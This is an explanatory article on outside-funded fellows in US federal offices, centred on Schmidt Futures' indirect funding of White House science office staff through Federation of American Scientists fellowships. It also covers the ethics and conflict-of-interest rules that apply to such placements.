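# Schmidt Futures' funding of White House science staff and the debate over outside-funded fellows in government

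## Who may pay a person who works in a federal office

An outside-funded fellow works temporarily in a government office while a private source pays all or part of their salary. US federal agencies have hosted such fellows for decades, many of them scientists on loan from universities. The practice became a public controversy in 2022, after Politico reported that money linked to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Critics have since also questioned outside funding for fellows who work on AI policy, especially those placed in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022. The law generally forbids private pay for government work, but its exceptions allow a good deal of it.

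### A small office that borrows its staff

OSTP advises the president on science and technology, which for some years has included AI. Under President Biden, its deputy chief technology officer, Lynne Parker, also led the government's National AI Initiative, issued recommendations on strengthening US AI research and contributed to the national strategic plan for AI. She was on loan from an outside employer at the time, according to *Governing by Assignment* (2024), a Stanford law study of borrowed federal staff by Cui, Ho and colleagues.

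The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has little money of its own. Congress gave it $8.0 million for each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026), and it had 24 full-time-equivalent positions in 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026. The number of people working there can be much higher. A staff list from October 2022 had 136 names, when OSTP reported 46 full-time equivalents. In 2020, under President Trump, 25 political and career staff worked with 46 others: 34 detailees, five fellows, three consultants and four people on assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets universities, nonprofits and some other bodies lend staff to federal agencies. Between January 2021 and August 2022, OSTP approved 32 IPA assignments. That total is not directly comparable with the 2020 figure, which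 covers a single year's staff. Eighteen of the 32 came from organisations other than universities, which is unusual for the IPA.

Cui and colleagues suggest that tight budgets and a belief that rotating people through the office brings new ideas may explain why OSTP relies so heavily on temporary staff, though they are not certain. Slow federal hiring and limited pay are further reasons. A competitive hire took 106 days on average in 2017, and the top base rate on the main federal pay scale was $152,771 in 2023, well below what a senior AI researcher can earn elsewhere. Congress also limits how many full-time equivalents an agency may have. Borrowed staff can help an agency stay within that limit, since the Comptroller General held in 1974, in a case about state employees, that a person on loan who stays on an outside payroll does not count against it.

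### The rule against outside salaries

Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) makes it an offence for an executive-branch official to take "any salary, or any contribution to or supplementation of salary" for government work from anyone but the government. A person, company or charity that pays the money also commits an offence. In *Supplementation of Salary*, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which interprets the ethics rules for the executive branch, gives the example of a highly paid executive who joins the government. The executive's old employer may not make up the difference between the two salaries.

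The ban does not cover money from a state, county or city treasury. It also exempts "special Government employees", a category for people who serve a limited number of days, and officials who serve without pay. Section 209 therefore does not stop a private body from supporting someone the government does not pay, even without IPA paperwork.

No exception in section 209 mentions the IPA. However, the IPA expressly lets an agency and an outside employer share the cost of a borrowed worker, and for that reason OGE concluded in a 2006 memo to agency ethics officials that such cost-sharing does not violate section 209, as Cui and colleagues report. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guidance page from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, the government's human resources agency), still lists section 209 among the laws that bind an assignee. OGE's reasoning covers the salary that the lending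 employer pays through the agreement. It would not cover a cheque from a donor straight to the assignee on top of that salary.

Outside funding of federal posts also raised a constitutional doubt. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which comes from outside the yearly appropriations process, and Cui and colleagues warned that the same reasoning might endanger federal posts that outside employers pay for. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view in May 2024, which removed most of the doubt.

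### How an assignment works

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 to strengthen state and local governments, not to bring fellows into the White House. In the first years most assignees went from federal agencies to states and cities, but after 1975 most came into the federal government. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 opened the programme to certain nonprofits, and by the late 1980s nearly nine in ten incoming assignees were academics. As early as 1977, a Carter administration task force recorded the complaint that the IPA had become a "buddy-buddy system" for getting round hiring limits, though it also thought a manager who used the IPA to do the job better deserved praise.

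The current regulation, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2006), lets federal agencies borrow staff from state, local and tribal governments, accredited colleges and universities, federally funded research centres, associations of governments or public officials, and some nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational, development or related services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency certifies that the nonprofit qualifies, using its articles of incorporation, bylaws, tax letter and any other evidence of what it does. The Office of Personnel Management treats a certification as permanent, and other agencies may rely on it.

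An assignee must have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days in a career position, so a nonprofit cannot hire someone and lend them out immediately. This condition is especially relevant to fellowship programmes that hire people in order to place them. OPM also expects the agreement to guarantee the assignee a job to go back to, and it tells agencies not to use the IPA to help people change careers.

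The agency, the lender and the assignee then sign a written agreement before the work starts. No central office has to approve it, and since 1997 agencies have not had to send copies to OPM. At a minimum the agreement should cover:

- the old and new positions, the period, and the goals of the assignment
- the benefit to each organisation, and a division of costs that reflects it
- salary, supervision, leave and benefits
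- how the assignee will use the new skills afterwards
- the federal conflict-of-interest laws that apply

OPM's list has no entry for where the lender gets its money.

An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can agree to two more. After four continuous years, the assignee has to return to the lender for at least twelve months before taking another assignment. Either organisation may end an assignment at any time. It also ends automatically if the assignee stops working for the lender, so a nonprofit that dismisses a fellow also removes that fellow from the federal office.

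Under the IPA, an assignee is either an appointee, who takes a temporary federal job on federal pay, or a detailee, who stays on the home employer's payroll and in its benefit plans. A detailee counts as a federal employee for the ethics laws but not for most other purposes. Nearly all incoming assignees appear to be detailees. Detailees may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but under OPM's guidance they may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees.

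The agency and the lender negotiate who covers the person's pay, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that the organisation that benefits most should bear the larger share, unless it cannot afford to. A full-time policy adviser would seem to benefit the host agency more than the lender, so an assignment that costs the agency nothing fits that advice poorly unless the agency can claim that it cannot afford to pay. OSTP, on $8 million a year, plausibly could. OPM also says that using assignments to get round personnel ceilings is contrary to the spirit of the programme. That is hard to reconcile with the history that Cui and colleagues trace, in which hiring limits are among the main reasons agencies use the IPA.

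### From a donor to a desk

A company cannot lend staff under the IPA because it is not on the list of eligible lenders and has no nonprofit tax letter. In 2002 Congress added an exception to section 209 for private-sector employees assigned to an agency, but that exception belongs to a separate program in a different chapter of the U.S. Code. However, the IPA certification papers describe only the lender, and a wealthy individual or corporate foundation that cannot lend an employee may still give money to a nonprofit that can.

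The case that began the dispute involved Schmidt Futures, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Day One Project, an FAS programme. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Futures in 2017 as a philanthropic venture to back scientific research and talented people. They ran it through a limited liability company, which fits none of the IPA's categories of lender. FAS is a science policy nonprofit that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. It employed the fellows whom Schmidt's money helped to support. The Day One Project has several donors, and its Talent Hub began placing fellows in federal agencies in 2021.

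A Schmidt Futures grant to FAS can be earmarked or pooled. If the grant is for a named person, post or subject, it is earmarked, and the donor has a say in what the government gets. If FAS combines it with other donors' money and decides how to spend it, the funding is pooled, and the link between the donor and any one position is looser. In both cases, FAS employs the fellow and pays the salary. The fellow works in the agency, on duties described in the three-party agreement, and must comply with ethics law just as a civil servant there must.

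The cost-sharing clause determines who pays for the work. The donor pays if the agency reimburses nothing, but if the agency reimburses in full, FAS can use the donor's money elsewhere. *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a newsletter item from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), states that the sponsoring organisation pays the salaries and the federal government does not. This oversimplifies the IPA. The General Services Administration, for example, fully reimburses universities for the academics it borrows to evaluate programmes, at $175,000 a year for senior academics and $125,000 for junior ones. One has to read a particular fellow's agreement to learn who bears the cost, and ask the lender to learn who funds the lender.

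### How common it is, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has a reliable count of IPA assignees across the government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on the programme. GAO recommended that OPM create a process for collecting the data, but OPM disagreed. At the four agencies GAO examined, including the Department of Energy and NASA, assignees from outside the federal government made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce each year from 2016 to 2020.

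Some agencies use the IPA much more than the average. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and brings in working scientists to help run its grant programmes, IPA assignees filled 12.3 percent of full-time-equivalent positions in 2022. According to a 2015 review, about half the staff of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, were rotating assignees. Other agencies therefore depend on the IPA as OSTP does, though NSF's assignees come mostly from universities, whose interests in federal policy differ from those of a donor-funded nonprofit.

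As of June 2026, the eCFR showed no amendment to the regulation later than 2012, but practice has changed considerably. In May 2025, NSF management announced in *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) that the agency would cut its temporary workforce, which includes temporary federal employees and IPA assignees, from 368 people to a target of 70. NSF planned to keep posts for key leadership and presidential priorities, including AI, and to fill them with existing assignees where possible.

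The same memo moved assignees out of senior jobs in which they supervised federal employees. This was a large change, since assignees held six of NSF's eight assistant director posts and 18 of its 36 division director posts in October 2024, as Zhang reports in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (2026). OPM had told agencies in 2022 that assignees could not supervise federal employees, but NSF's inspector general found that the agency kept appointing them to jobs that required it. By May 2026, career staff headed seven of the eight directorates and the eighth post was vacant. NSF told Zhang that outside employees no longer supervised federal ones.

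Under the Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (2025), the Office of the Secretary of Energy must approve every assignment of laboratory contractor staff to the White House, the Executive Office of the President or Congress, regardless of length or who pays. Assignments to other agencies need its approval only if the laboratory bears more than 20 percent of the cost. The notice, issued in December 2025, revised the paperwork for an existing requirement. It applies to the department's own laboratories, not to nonprofits such as FAS.

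## What was reported about the White House science office, and the replies

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from two Politico articles by Alex Thompson. The first, on March 28, 2022, described Eric Schmidt's ties to OSTP. The second, on December 22, 2022, covered FAS fellows at other agencies. Thompson worked from internal e-mails and interviews with current and former staff. Later articles, press releases and letters mostly repeat Thompson's findings, so they add little independent confirmation. A few sources are independent of Politico: a whistleblower complaint, a White House staff announcement, a statement from Schmidt Futures, and a watchdog group's search of public web pages.

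### Inside the office in 2021

President Biden chose the geneticist Eric Lander to run OSTP. Lander had headed the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts whose board Schmidt chaired. According to *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office*, The Independent's reprint of a Washington Post report, Lander started in January 2021 as a paid consultant and became director after the Senate confirmed him at the end of May. Rachel Wallace, a civil servant for 21 years, had been OSTP's general counsel and chief operating officer since August 2020. Her job included advising the office on ethics law.

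Thompson wrote in a Twitter thread, copied by the conservative site Twitchy, that Tom Kalil, the chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, also worked for OSTP as an unpaid consultant while staying on Schmidt's payroll. Kalil had served in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Tom Kalil*. In a 2019 podcast interview, he called the IPA programme "very underappreciated" and noted that for-profit companies could not sponsor assignees, according to *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project. Because Kalil took no government salary, the ban on outside pay would not have stopped Schmidt Futures from paying him, but that does not settle whether his advice could have affected his employer's interests.

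The best-documented case is Marc Aidinoff's. In August 2021 Elaine Ho, then OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote in an internal e-mail that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc". Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden, was to join OSTP as a "Day One" fellow of FAS, and Ho had already been in touch with the office's contact at FAS. Politico obtained the e-mail, and Senator Chuck Grassley (2023) later quoted it in a letter to OSTP. Aidinoff spent six weeks as a fellow, then became acting chief of staff, and the fellowship ended.

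The White House (2022) announced on January 20, 2022, that Aidinoff would be chief of staff, and said that he had been a senior adviser and acting chief of staff since the previous fall. It did not mention the fellowship. These dates are consistent with Politico's account, but the outside money paid Aidinoff for only six weeks, before he took the senior post. Some summaries make this timing unclear. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House Science*, for example, listed "Chief of Staff Marc Aidinoff" among the employees whose pay Schmidt had funded, which could suggest that a donor was paying the chief of staff.

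An IPA assignee must first work for the lending organization for 90 days, but Aidinoff's fellowship had not begun in August and was over by the fall. His White House biography lists no earlier job at FAS. Either FAS had employed him for longer than the public record suggests, he joined the White House by another legal route, or the parties did not meet the condition. His agreement would show which, but it is not public.

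Press coverage of the first Politico article does not name the second employee whose salary Schmidt Futures indirectly paid. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), citing Politico's article, reports that OSTP's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. This supports Wallace's account that the legal team was worried and, to some extent, OSTP's later claim that its lawyers reviewed such arrangements and acted on them.

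### Lander's resignation and Wallace's complaint

Lander resigned on February 7, 2022, over his treatment of staff. A White House investigation had found credible evidence that he bullied them, in breach of the administration's workplace policy. An OSTP spokesperson confirmed the breach and said that "corrective action" had followed, according to Axios' *Biden science adviser Eric Lander resigns after violating workplace policy* (2022). BuzzFeed News' *Eric Lander Has Resigned As Biden's Science Adviser After Bullying Staff* reported that the House Science Committee's Democratic chair and senior Republican had asked Biden for the investigation report.

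The published findings of that investigation do not concern Schmidt's money. People easily confuse the two matters because Wallace was central to both. In February 2021 and again in June, she complained to the White House Counsel's Office about Lander's conduct, and her complaints led to the investigation. Lander meanwhile demoted her to deputy counsel, which she called retaliation. He denied retaliating, and the investigators judged the reassignment appropriate.

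In March 2022 the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed another complaint on behalf of Wallace and several anonymous colleagues. It went to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal employees, and to committees in both houses of Congress. Most of it dealt with bullying, retaliation and decisions that Lander allegedly made before the Senate had confirmed him. It also alleged that Lander had let staff take money from outside bodies while they worked at the White House, although Wallace had warned that this broke ethics rules.

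A White House official denied any ethics violation and told the Post that Congress had given agencies "multiple pathways" for using non-federal staff. The official also said that ethics counsel had approved the arrangements. The official's reply did not identify which lawyer gave the approval or when, an important gap because the office's own general counsel, Wallace, said she had objected. Wallace was well placed to know what the legal team thought, but she was also in a dispute with her employer and was seeking reinstatement and damages, so her account needs supporting documents. Politico reported that e-mails from Wallace and other members of the legal team regularly flagged possible conflicts involving Schmidt. This supports her account, but the e-mails are not public.

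The Tech Transparency Project says that Wallace filed her complaint after Politico's March article and because of Schmidt's influence. Both points appear to be wrong, because the Daily Beast's item on that article describes the complaint as already filed, and the funding allegation was only one part of the complaint.

No published outcome of the complaint has been found. In June 2026, a Rachel Wallace signed as certifying ethics official on the financial disclosure of OSTP's current director, Michael Kratsios (2026). If she is the same person, she again has a senior ethics role at the office, but the signature does not show how her complaint ended.

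### The March 2022 article and its critics

Thompson's first article made the funding dispute widely known. Besides the two salaries, it reported that more than a dozen officials in the 140-person office had been "associates" of Schmidt's, including current and former employees, in a passage that House Republicans' *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022) quoted the next day. Thompson based this count on interviews and internal e-mails. The count is a much weaker finding than the two salaries because "associate" is a loose word. It could cover someone on Schmidt's payroll, or someone who had once worked at a firm where Schmidt sat on the board, as Aidinoff had at the data company Civis Analytics.

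Wallace told Politico that she and other lawyers had noticed "a large number of staff" with financial ties to Schmidt Futures and were increasingly concerned about its influence through them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office* reports that she also said the office under Lander had tried to arrange for Schmidt's foundation to pay more of its staff, a claim that rests mainly on her word.

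In Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's charity paid salaries of 2 Biden science advisors* (2022), OSTP replied that a small office with a $5 million budget had to bring in experts quickly to deal with problems such as climate change and future pandemics. Its staff came from other agencies, universities and elsewhere. A spokesperson said OSTP's lawyers reviewed each newcomer for possible conflicts of interest and ordered recusals or other remedies where necessary. In its reply, OSTP neither denied the two salaries nor gave an example of a recusal.

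Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, published the most detailed criticism a few days later. Schmidt, in Winters' view, already had great influence on US AI policy and stood to profit from it. He had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that urged the government to spend much more on AI. EPIC had sued that commission for ignoring transparency law, and a court ordered it to open its meetings and records. The government still withheld Schmidt's 38-page conflict-of-interest disclosure in full. Winters listed these business interests, among others:

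- SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company spun out of Google's parent company, in which Schmidt was a founding investor
- Rebellion Defense, a contractor that builds AI for the military, in which he was an early investor
- Abacus.AI, an AI start-up in which he had invested
- D. E. Shaw, a $60 billion hedge fund in which he held a 20 percent stake
- Civis Analytics, which he helped to found and on whose board he sat

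The list shows why the funding worried people. OSTP worked on AI, and Aidinoff's duties as chief of staff included coordinating its work on "algorithmic accountability", which could affect such companies. But Winters did not identify any OSTP decision that a Schmidt-funded employee had steered to benefit one of the listed companies. He wanted Congress to fund agencies well enough that they would not need outside groups with conflicts of interest to help develop policy.

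### Did Schmidt Futures choose whom to fund?

Schmidt Futures replied on the day the first article appeared. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) called OSTP "chronically underfunded" and said that the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff agencies for more than 25 years. It cited the 1976 law that created OSTP and encourages its director to use the services and personnel of private organisations. According to the statement, Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the FAS Talent Hub, a neutral party distributed the money according to need, and Schmidt Futures had "no control over specific appointments, policies or agencies" that the money supported. The statement also said that Schmidt Futures staff had made no policy decisions through OSTP and that OSTP had kept full discretion over hiring.

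This is hard to reconcile with Ho's e-mail, in which the Energy Department had obtained money from Schmidt Futures specifically for Aidinoff. The two accounts could both be true if officials picked Aidinoff first and then looked for someone to pay him. Schmidt Futures would not have selected him, so its wording about control would be accurate. But the money would have been earmarked for him, and a donor that can decline to pay for a named candidate has some say over who gets the job. The money also would not have come from a common fund divided up by a neutral party, as the statement describes.

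Ho may also have used the wrong name. Politico's December article reported that White House officials sometimes viewed FAS and Schmidt Futures "interchangeably". If "Schmidt Futures" was office shorthand for the Day One fund, FAS may have paid Aidinoff out of pooled money without anyone at Schmidt Futures having heard of him. The word "secured" fits a specific commitment better than a loose use of the name. Still, Ho worked at OSTP and was describing what another department had done, so this reading depends heavily on one second-hand sentence.

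Three sets of records, none of them public, would probably settle the question: the grant agreement between Schmidt Futures and FAS, the Energy Department's messages to either of them in the summer of 2021, and FAS's record of who approved Aidinoff's pay. Schmidt Futures did earmark some of the money it gave FAS. The FAS annual report for 2021, as the Tech Transparency Project cites it, credits Schmidt Futures with funding a Day One project on the Pentagon's budgeting process, which was to produce lists of candidates for a defence commission and its staff. That grant was for work on a subject, not for a fellow, and the statement's claim of no control covered only the Talent Hub.

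### Two dozen fellows in other agencies

The dispute spread beyond OSTP in December 2022. In a report dated December 20, the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, counted at least 24 FAS fellows in federal posts. It compared the list of fellows on the FAS website with archived versions, then searched staff pages, biographies and conference programmes for links to Schmidt. The count appears to consist of 22 people on the current list and two whom FAS had removed.

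Public records confirm some of the reported ties between government fellows and Schmidt Futures. John Whitmer, a fellow at the Education Department, also advised Schmidt Futures and was listed in other professional material as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". Jonathan Lipman was on the Schmidt Futures staff page while he was an FAS fellow at the General Services Administration. Lisa Einstein, another fellow, had recently held a Schmidt Futures fellowship.

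The report asserts that Schmidt was using the IPA to "install his allies" across the government, but for most of the 24 fellows it shows no personal link to him, only a post in a field where he had investments. For instance, six fellows worked at the Energy Department, and Schmidt had invested in clean energy companies. One fellow worked on immigration and AI at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and the report suggests that Rebellion Defense had contracts with that agency. Its evidence is an interview in which an engineer recalled meeting some of the company's founders while working with the agency, which does not show that the company had a contract.

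Lipman's name disappeared from the FAS list between March 23 and March 29, 2022, around the time of Politico's first article. The report infers that FAS was hiding the connection. The timing gives that inference some support, but FAS later removed the name of another fellow who had no known link to Schmidt, so it may just have been updating the page.

Two days after the date on that report, Politico reported that Schmidt was helping to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials. The Washington Times (2022) listed the places where Politico had found FAS fellows, including the Council of Economic Advisers, the Federal Trade Commission and the departments of Energy, Education, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Homeland Security. At least six were in the Office of Evaluation Sciences at the General Services Administration, which tests how well government programmes work. The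 newspaper's own summary wrongly placed all the jobs in the White House. It also said that Schmidt Futures covered the salaries, although Schmidt Futures was one of more than 20 backers of the Day One Project.

Politico's article put Schmidt Futures' share of the project's contributions below 30 percent. Most of the money therefore came from other donors, but "one of 20" understates Schmidt Futures' role, since an equal share would be 5 percent. The percentage doesn't show who paid for a particular fellow, which would require FAS's accounts. Schmidt Futures paid less than 30 percent of each fellow's costs if FAS pooled all the contributions, but it could have paid all of one salary and none of another if donors earmarked their gifts. Donors may also have paid little or nothing for the General Services Administration's six fellows if the agency reimbursed FAS in full, as it does universities.

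Schmidt's spokesperson told Politico that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and that the fellows worked on policies that would benefit the public, not him. The White House denied that Schmidt influenced policy and pointed to its ethics rules, which it called the strictest of any administration. In The Washington Times' account of these replies, neither the spokesperson nor the White House explained how FAS matched donors to fellows.

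### Grassley's letters to ten agencies

On January 10, 2023, Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to ten federal departments, agencies and offices. He asked OSTP for a list of everyone who had worked there under the IPA during the Biden administration, with their duties, and a second list of those whose pay came wholly or partly from FAS. He also requested the assignment agreements, all records that mentioned Schmidt or FAS, all communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures, and an explanation of how the office checked assignees for conflicts. He sent similar letters to the General Services Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. The deadline was January 24.

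The letters contain almost no new evidence, since their footnotes on Schmidt's role lead back to Politico. But they do contain the right questions, addressed to the people who could answer them. In the letter to the Energy Department, Grassley wrote that it was "unclear" why the department had been involved in finding money for Aidinoff, and the records he requested should have included any messages between the department and Schmidt Futures. Grassley also argued that an IPA assignment must serve what OPM's guidance calls a "sound public purpose", and that serving a company or its shareholders is not one.

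Cui and colleagues called the attention to the IPA "both warranted and confused". They complained that critics treated very different jobs as one. An assignee who runs a program that would normally need a Senate-confirmed head raises serious questions of accountability, far more than a statistician who evaluates a program part-time. Politico's count of two dozen included people at both the Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Evaluation Sciences, so it is a poor guide to how much influence the fellows had.

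Grassley was then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, according to Federal News Network. But Democrats held the Senate, and a minority senator cannot compel an agency to hand over documents. COSSA doubted that the inquiry would make much progress. No reply from any of the ten agencies appears to be public. Some may have answered Grassley privately, but no one has publicly explained the Energy Department's part in Aidinoff's funding.

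## How to check an outside-funded placement for conflicts of interest

OSTP said in 2022 that its lawyers checked each newcomer for conflicts of interest, but it did not say how. Federal ethics law has strict rules about a fellow's employer but few about that employer's funders. A fellow on loan from a nonprofit must stay out of a decision on a grant to that nonprofit, but may be free to work on a contract for a donor's company unless an ethics officer steps in.

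### Five questions for the ethics officer

An officer can work through a placement in this order:

1. Who legally employs the fellow? The assignment agreement names the employer, and the law treats the employer's financial interests as the fellow's own.
2. Who funds the employer? The agreement need not answer this, and charities can generally keep donors' names out of their public tax returns. The officer has to ask the nonprofit.
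3. Did the donor earmark the money, and who chose the fellow? Earmarked money calls for closer scrutiny.
4. What will the fellow work on? The officer needs a list of the actual contracts, grants, rules and reports, because a title such as "senior adviser" gives little away.
5. Which of those matters could affect the finances of the fellow, the employer or a donor, and what should the agency do about each one?

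The usual remedy is recusal, meaning the fellow takes no part in the matter. A waiver lets the fellow take part despite a financial interest, but the agency must first decide in writing that the interest is too small to affect the fellow's work. Disclosing a tie does not remove it, so disclosure cannot replace a recusal that the law requires. If a fellow would have to stay out of most of the job, the agency should change the job or refuse the placement.

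### Whose interests count

The main conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of title 18 (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*), makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Advice and recommendations count as taking part, so a fellow with no decision-making power can still break the law. Employees must recuse themselves when the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640*.

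The statute also attributes other people's interests to the employee. The list, which PocketLaw's *Section 208 Acts affecting a personal financial interest* reproduces, covers:

- a spouse, minor child or general partner
- an organisation that the employee serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- anyone with whom the employee is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about a future job

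A fellow is not treated as sharing the financial interests of a donor to the fellow's employer. Schmidt Futures' funding of FAS therefore did not by itself make Eric Schmidt's investments the interests of an FAS fellow. A donor's interests do count if the fellow also works for the donor. Tom Kalil stayed on Schmidt's payroll while advising OSTP, so his employer's interests would have counted as his own if his unpaid consultancy made him a government employee. The interests of a donor's company also count if a fellow starts to discuss a job there. Fellowships are short and fellows need a next job, so an officer should ask about job discussions again during the placement.

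The statute also applies only to a "particular matter". Under the regulation that Cui and colleagues quote, this means action aimed at particular people or organisations, or at a distinct group of them. Contracts and grants qualify, and a rule for a single industry can too, but broad policy that affects a large and diverse group does not. Without this limit, an official who owned a few shares could hardly work on economic policy.

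An extra exemption lets a full-time assignee on leave from a university help write general rules for a grant programme that funds the university. The exemption does not cover nonprofits such as FAS, so their fellows face a stricter rule.

Good intentions are not a defence under section 208. In 1993 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered a government inventor who had licensed her foreign patent rights to a company. The government wanted the company to develop the invention with her help, but the office concluded that her licence barred her from the research. Schmidt's spokesperson said that the FAS fellows' work would benefit the public, but a public benefit would not excuse a fellow who had a financial interest in a matter.

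### Impartiality and representation

A separate regulation, 5 C.F.R. § 2635.502, covers relationships that could make an official look partial. When someone close to the official, including a business contact or recent employer, is a party to a matter, the official must consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. If so, the official should stay out of the matter unless the agency authorises the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* notes that such rules, unlike section 208, can cover past affiliations, though only for a limited time.

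The impartiality rule is also narrower than section 208 because it generally applies only to matters with specific parties, such as contracts, grants, licences, investigations and lawsuits. The Office of Government Ethics (2006) explained to agencies that general rulemaking, legislation and policy fall outside that category.

A donor who gave to a pool and never dealt with the fellow probably has none of the relationships the rule names, but a donor who signed a fellowship contract with the fellow might have one. Under the rule, officials worried about some other tie should also raise it with the agency. This provision is an officer's best way to address a concern about a donor, but it works only if the fellow or the officer knows who the donor is.

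Two more criminal statutes restrict what fellows may do for others. Section 203 bars a federal employee from being paid to represent someone before the government, and section 205 bars most such representation even when unpaid. A fellow therefore cannot help their home nonprofit argue for a federal grant. Both statutes are less strict for special government employees.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a nonprofit lends a fellow to a federal agency and pays the fellow $150,000 a year from a pool of donations. One donor gave 29 percent of the pool, so that donor's proportional share of the salary is $43,500. The donor owns a company that sells AI software. The fellow has never worked for the donor, has no shares in the company and is not looking for a job there.

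| Task | Section 208 | Impartiality rule | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help write a national AI research strategy | Does not apply, because the policy is broad | Does not apply, because there are no specific parties | Allow, and tell colleagues about the donor |
| Help choose the winner of a contract on which the donor's company bids | Probably does not apply, because the donor's interest is not attributed to the fellow | May apply, depending on how the tie looks | Recuse |
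| Review a grant application from the nonprofit | Applies, because the nonprofit employs the fellow | Applies | Recuse, unless the agency grants a waiver in advance |

The contract is harder to judge because only the grant clearly falls under the criminal statute, even though the donor could gain far more from the contract than the nonprofit could from a modest grant. An agency can easily avoid this problem by having someone else handle the contract.

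The officer also needs to keep watching the strategy. The Office of Government Ethics warned that many government matters change as they develop, and that officials sometimes have to decide when a specific party first becomes involved. If the strategy led to a programme for which only three companies could compete, the officer would have to review the fellow's role again.

The 29 percent figure has no legal significance by itself, because neither rule sets a threshold for a donor's share. If the donor had earmarked the whole $150,000 for this fellow, the results under section 208 would be the same, but the closer tie would make it much harder to defend letting the fellow work on the contract.

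### Two checks that failed

Cui and colleagues describe a 1997 examination by the Defense Department's inspector general of a manager on loan from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The manager worked in the office responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. The Pentagon paid the manager's salary for fiscal year 1993, and Livermore paid it after that. The manager then directed $40.8 million of procurement for 1995 and 1996 to specific contractors, including about $11 million to Livermore. The office asked for a waiver only after the manager had started work. Comparing the manager's employer with the list of contractors would have revealed the conflict.

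The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made more mistakes, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Appointment Created an Inherent Conflict of Interest* (2015). In February 2011, HUD put the deputy director of the Council of Large Public Housing Authorities in charge of public housing policy. She kept her job at the council, an industry group whose members manage 40 percent of the country's public housing, and returned to it three years later.

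According to her assignment agreement, someone had reviewed the conflict-of-interest laws with her, but HUD's ethics lawyers had not examined the appointment beforehand. The council's director had reportedly raised concerns about a conflict almost three months before the appointment began. At HUD she did not recuse herself from dealings with the council, which sent her blind copies of its letters to HUD's leaders. She hired one of her former council staff for a permanent HUD job. Her office drafted notices that would have loosened checks on tenants' incomes, a change that industry groups wanted. The inspector general concluded that HUD could not know whether her position had improperly influenced its policies.

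HUD, not a private donor, paid for this assignment. It reimbursed the council for her full salary, which was about $40,000 more than the top rate for the post. The conflict came from the job she had kept, so an officer who asked only where the money came from would have missed it. Policy work is usually assumed to be safe from conflicts, but that assumption did not hold here because her work concerned rules for a distinct group of housing authorities. In a follow-up audit, *Management of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Agreements* (2016), the inspector general found that HUD had not negotiated, carried out or managed its IPA agreements effectively.

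### Missing forms and missing records

Financial disclosure should help an officer find conflicts early. Under the rules GAO describes, a detailee must file a public report if the agency has designated the post for public filing and the person will serve more than 60 days in the year. A detailee with ad hoc duties generally doesn't have to file one. The agency can ask for a confidential report instead if the work involves, for example, contracts, grants or regulation.

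Agencies have applied these rules poorly. The HUD policy chief filed her first report more than two years late, after the inspector general asked about it. HUD's lawyers first told her to file the public form, later decided she had not needed to, and finally said she should have filed the confidential one. Only three of HUD's 16 assignees in fiscal years 2011 to 2013 filed the required reports.

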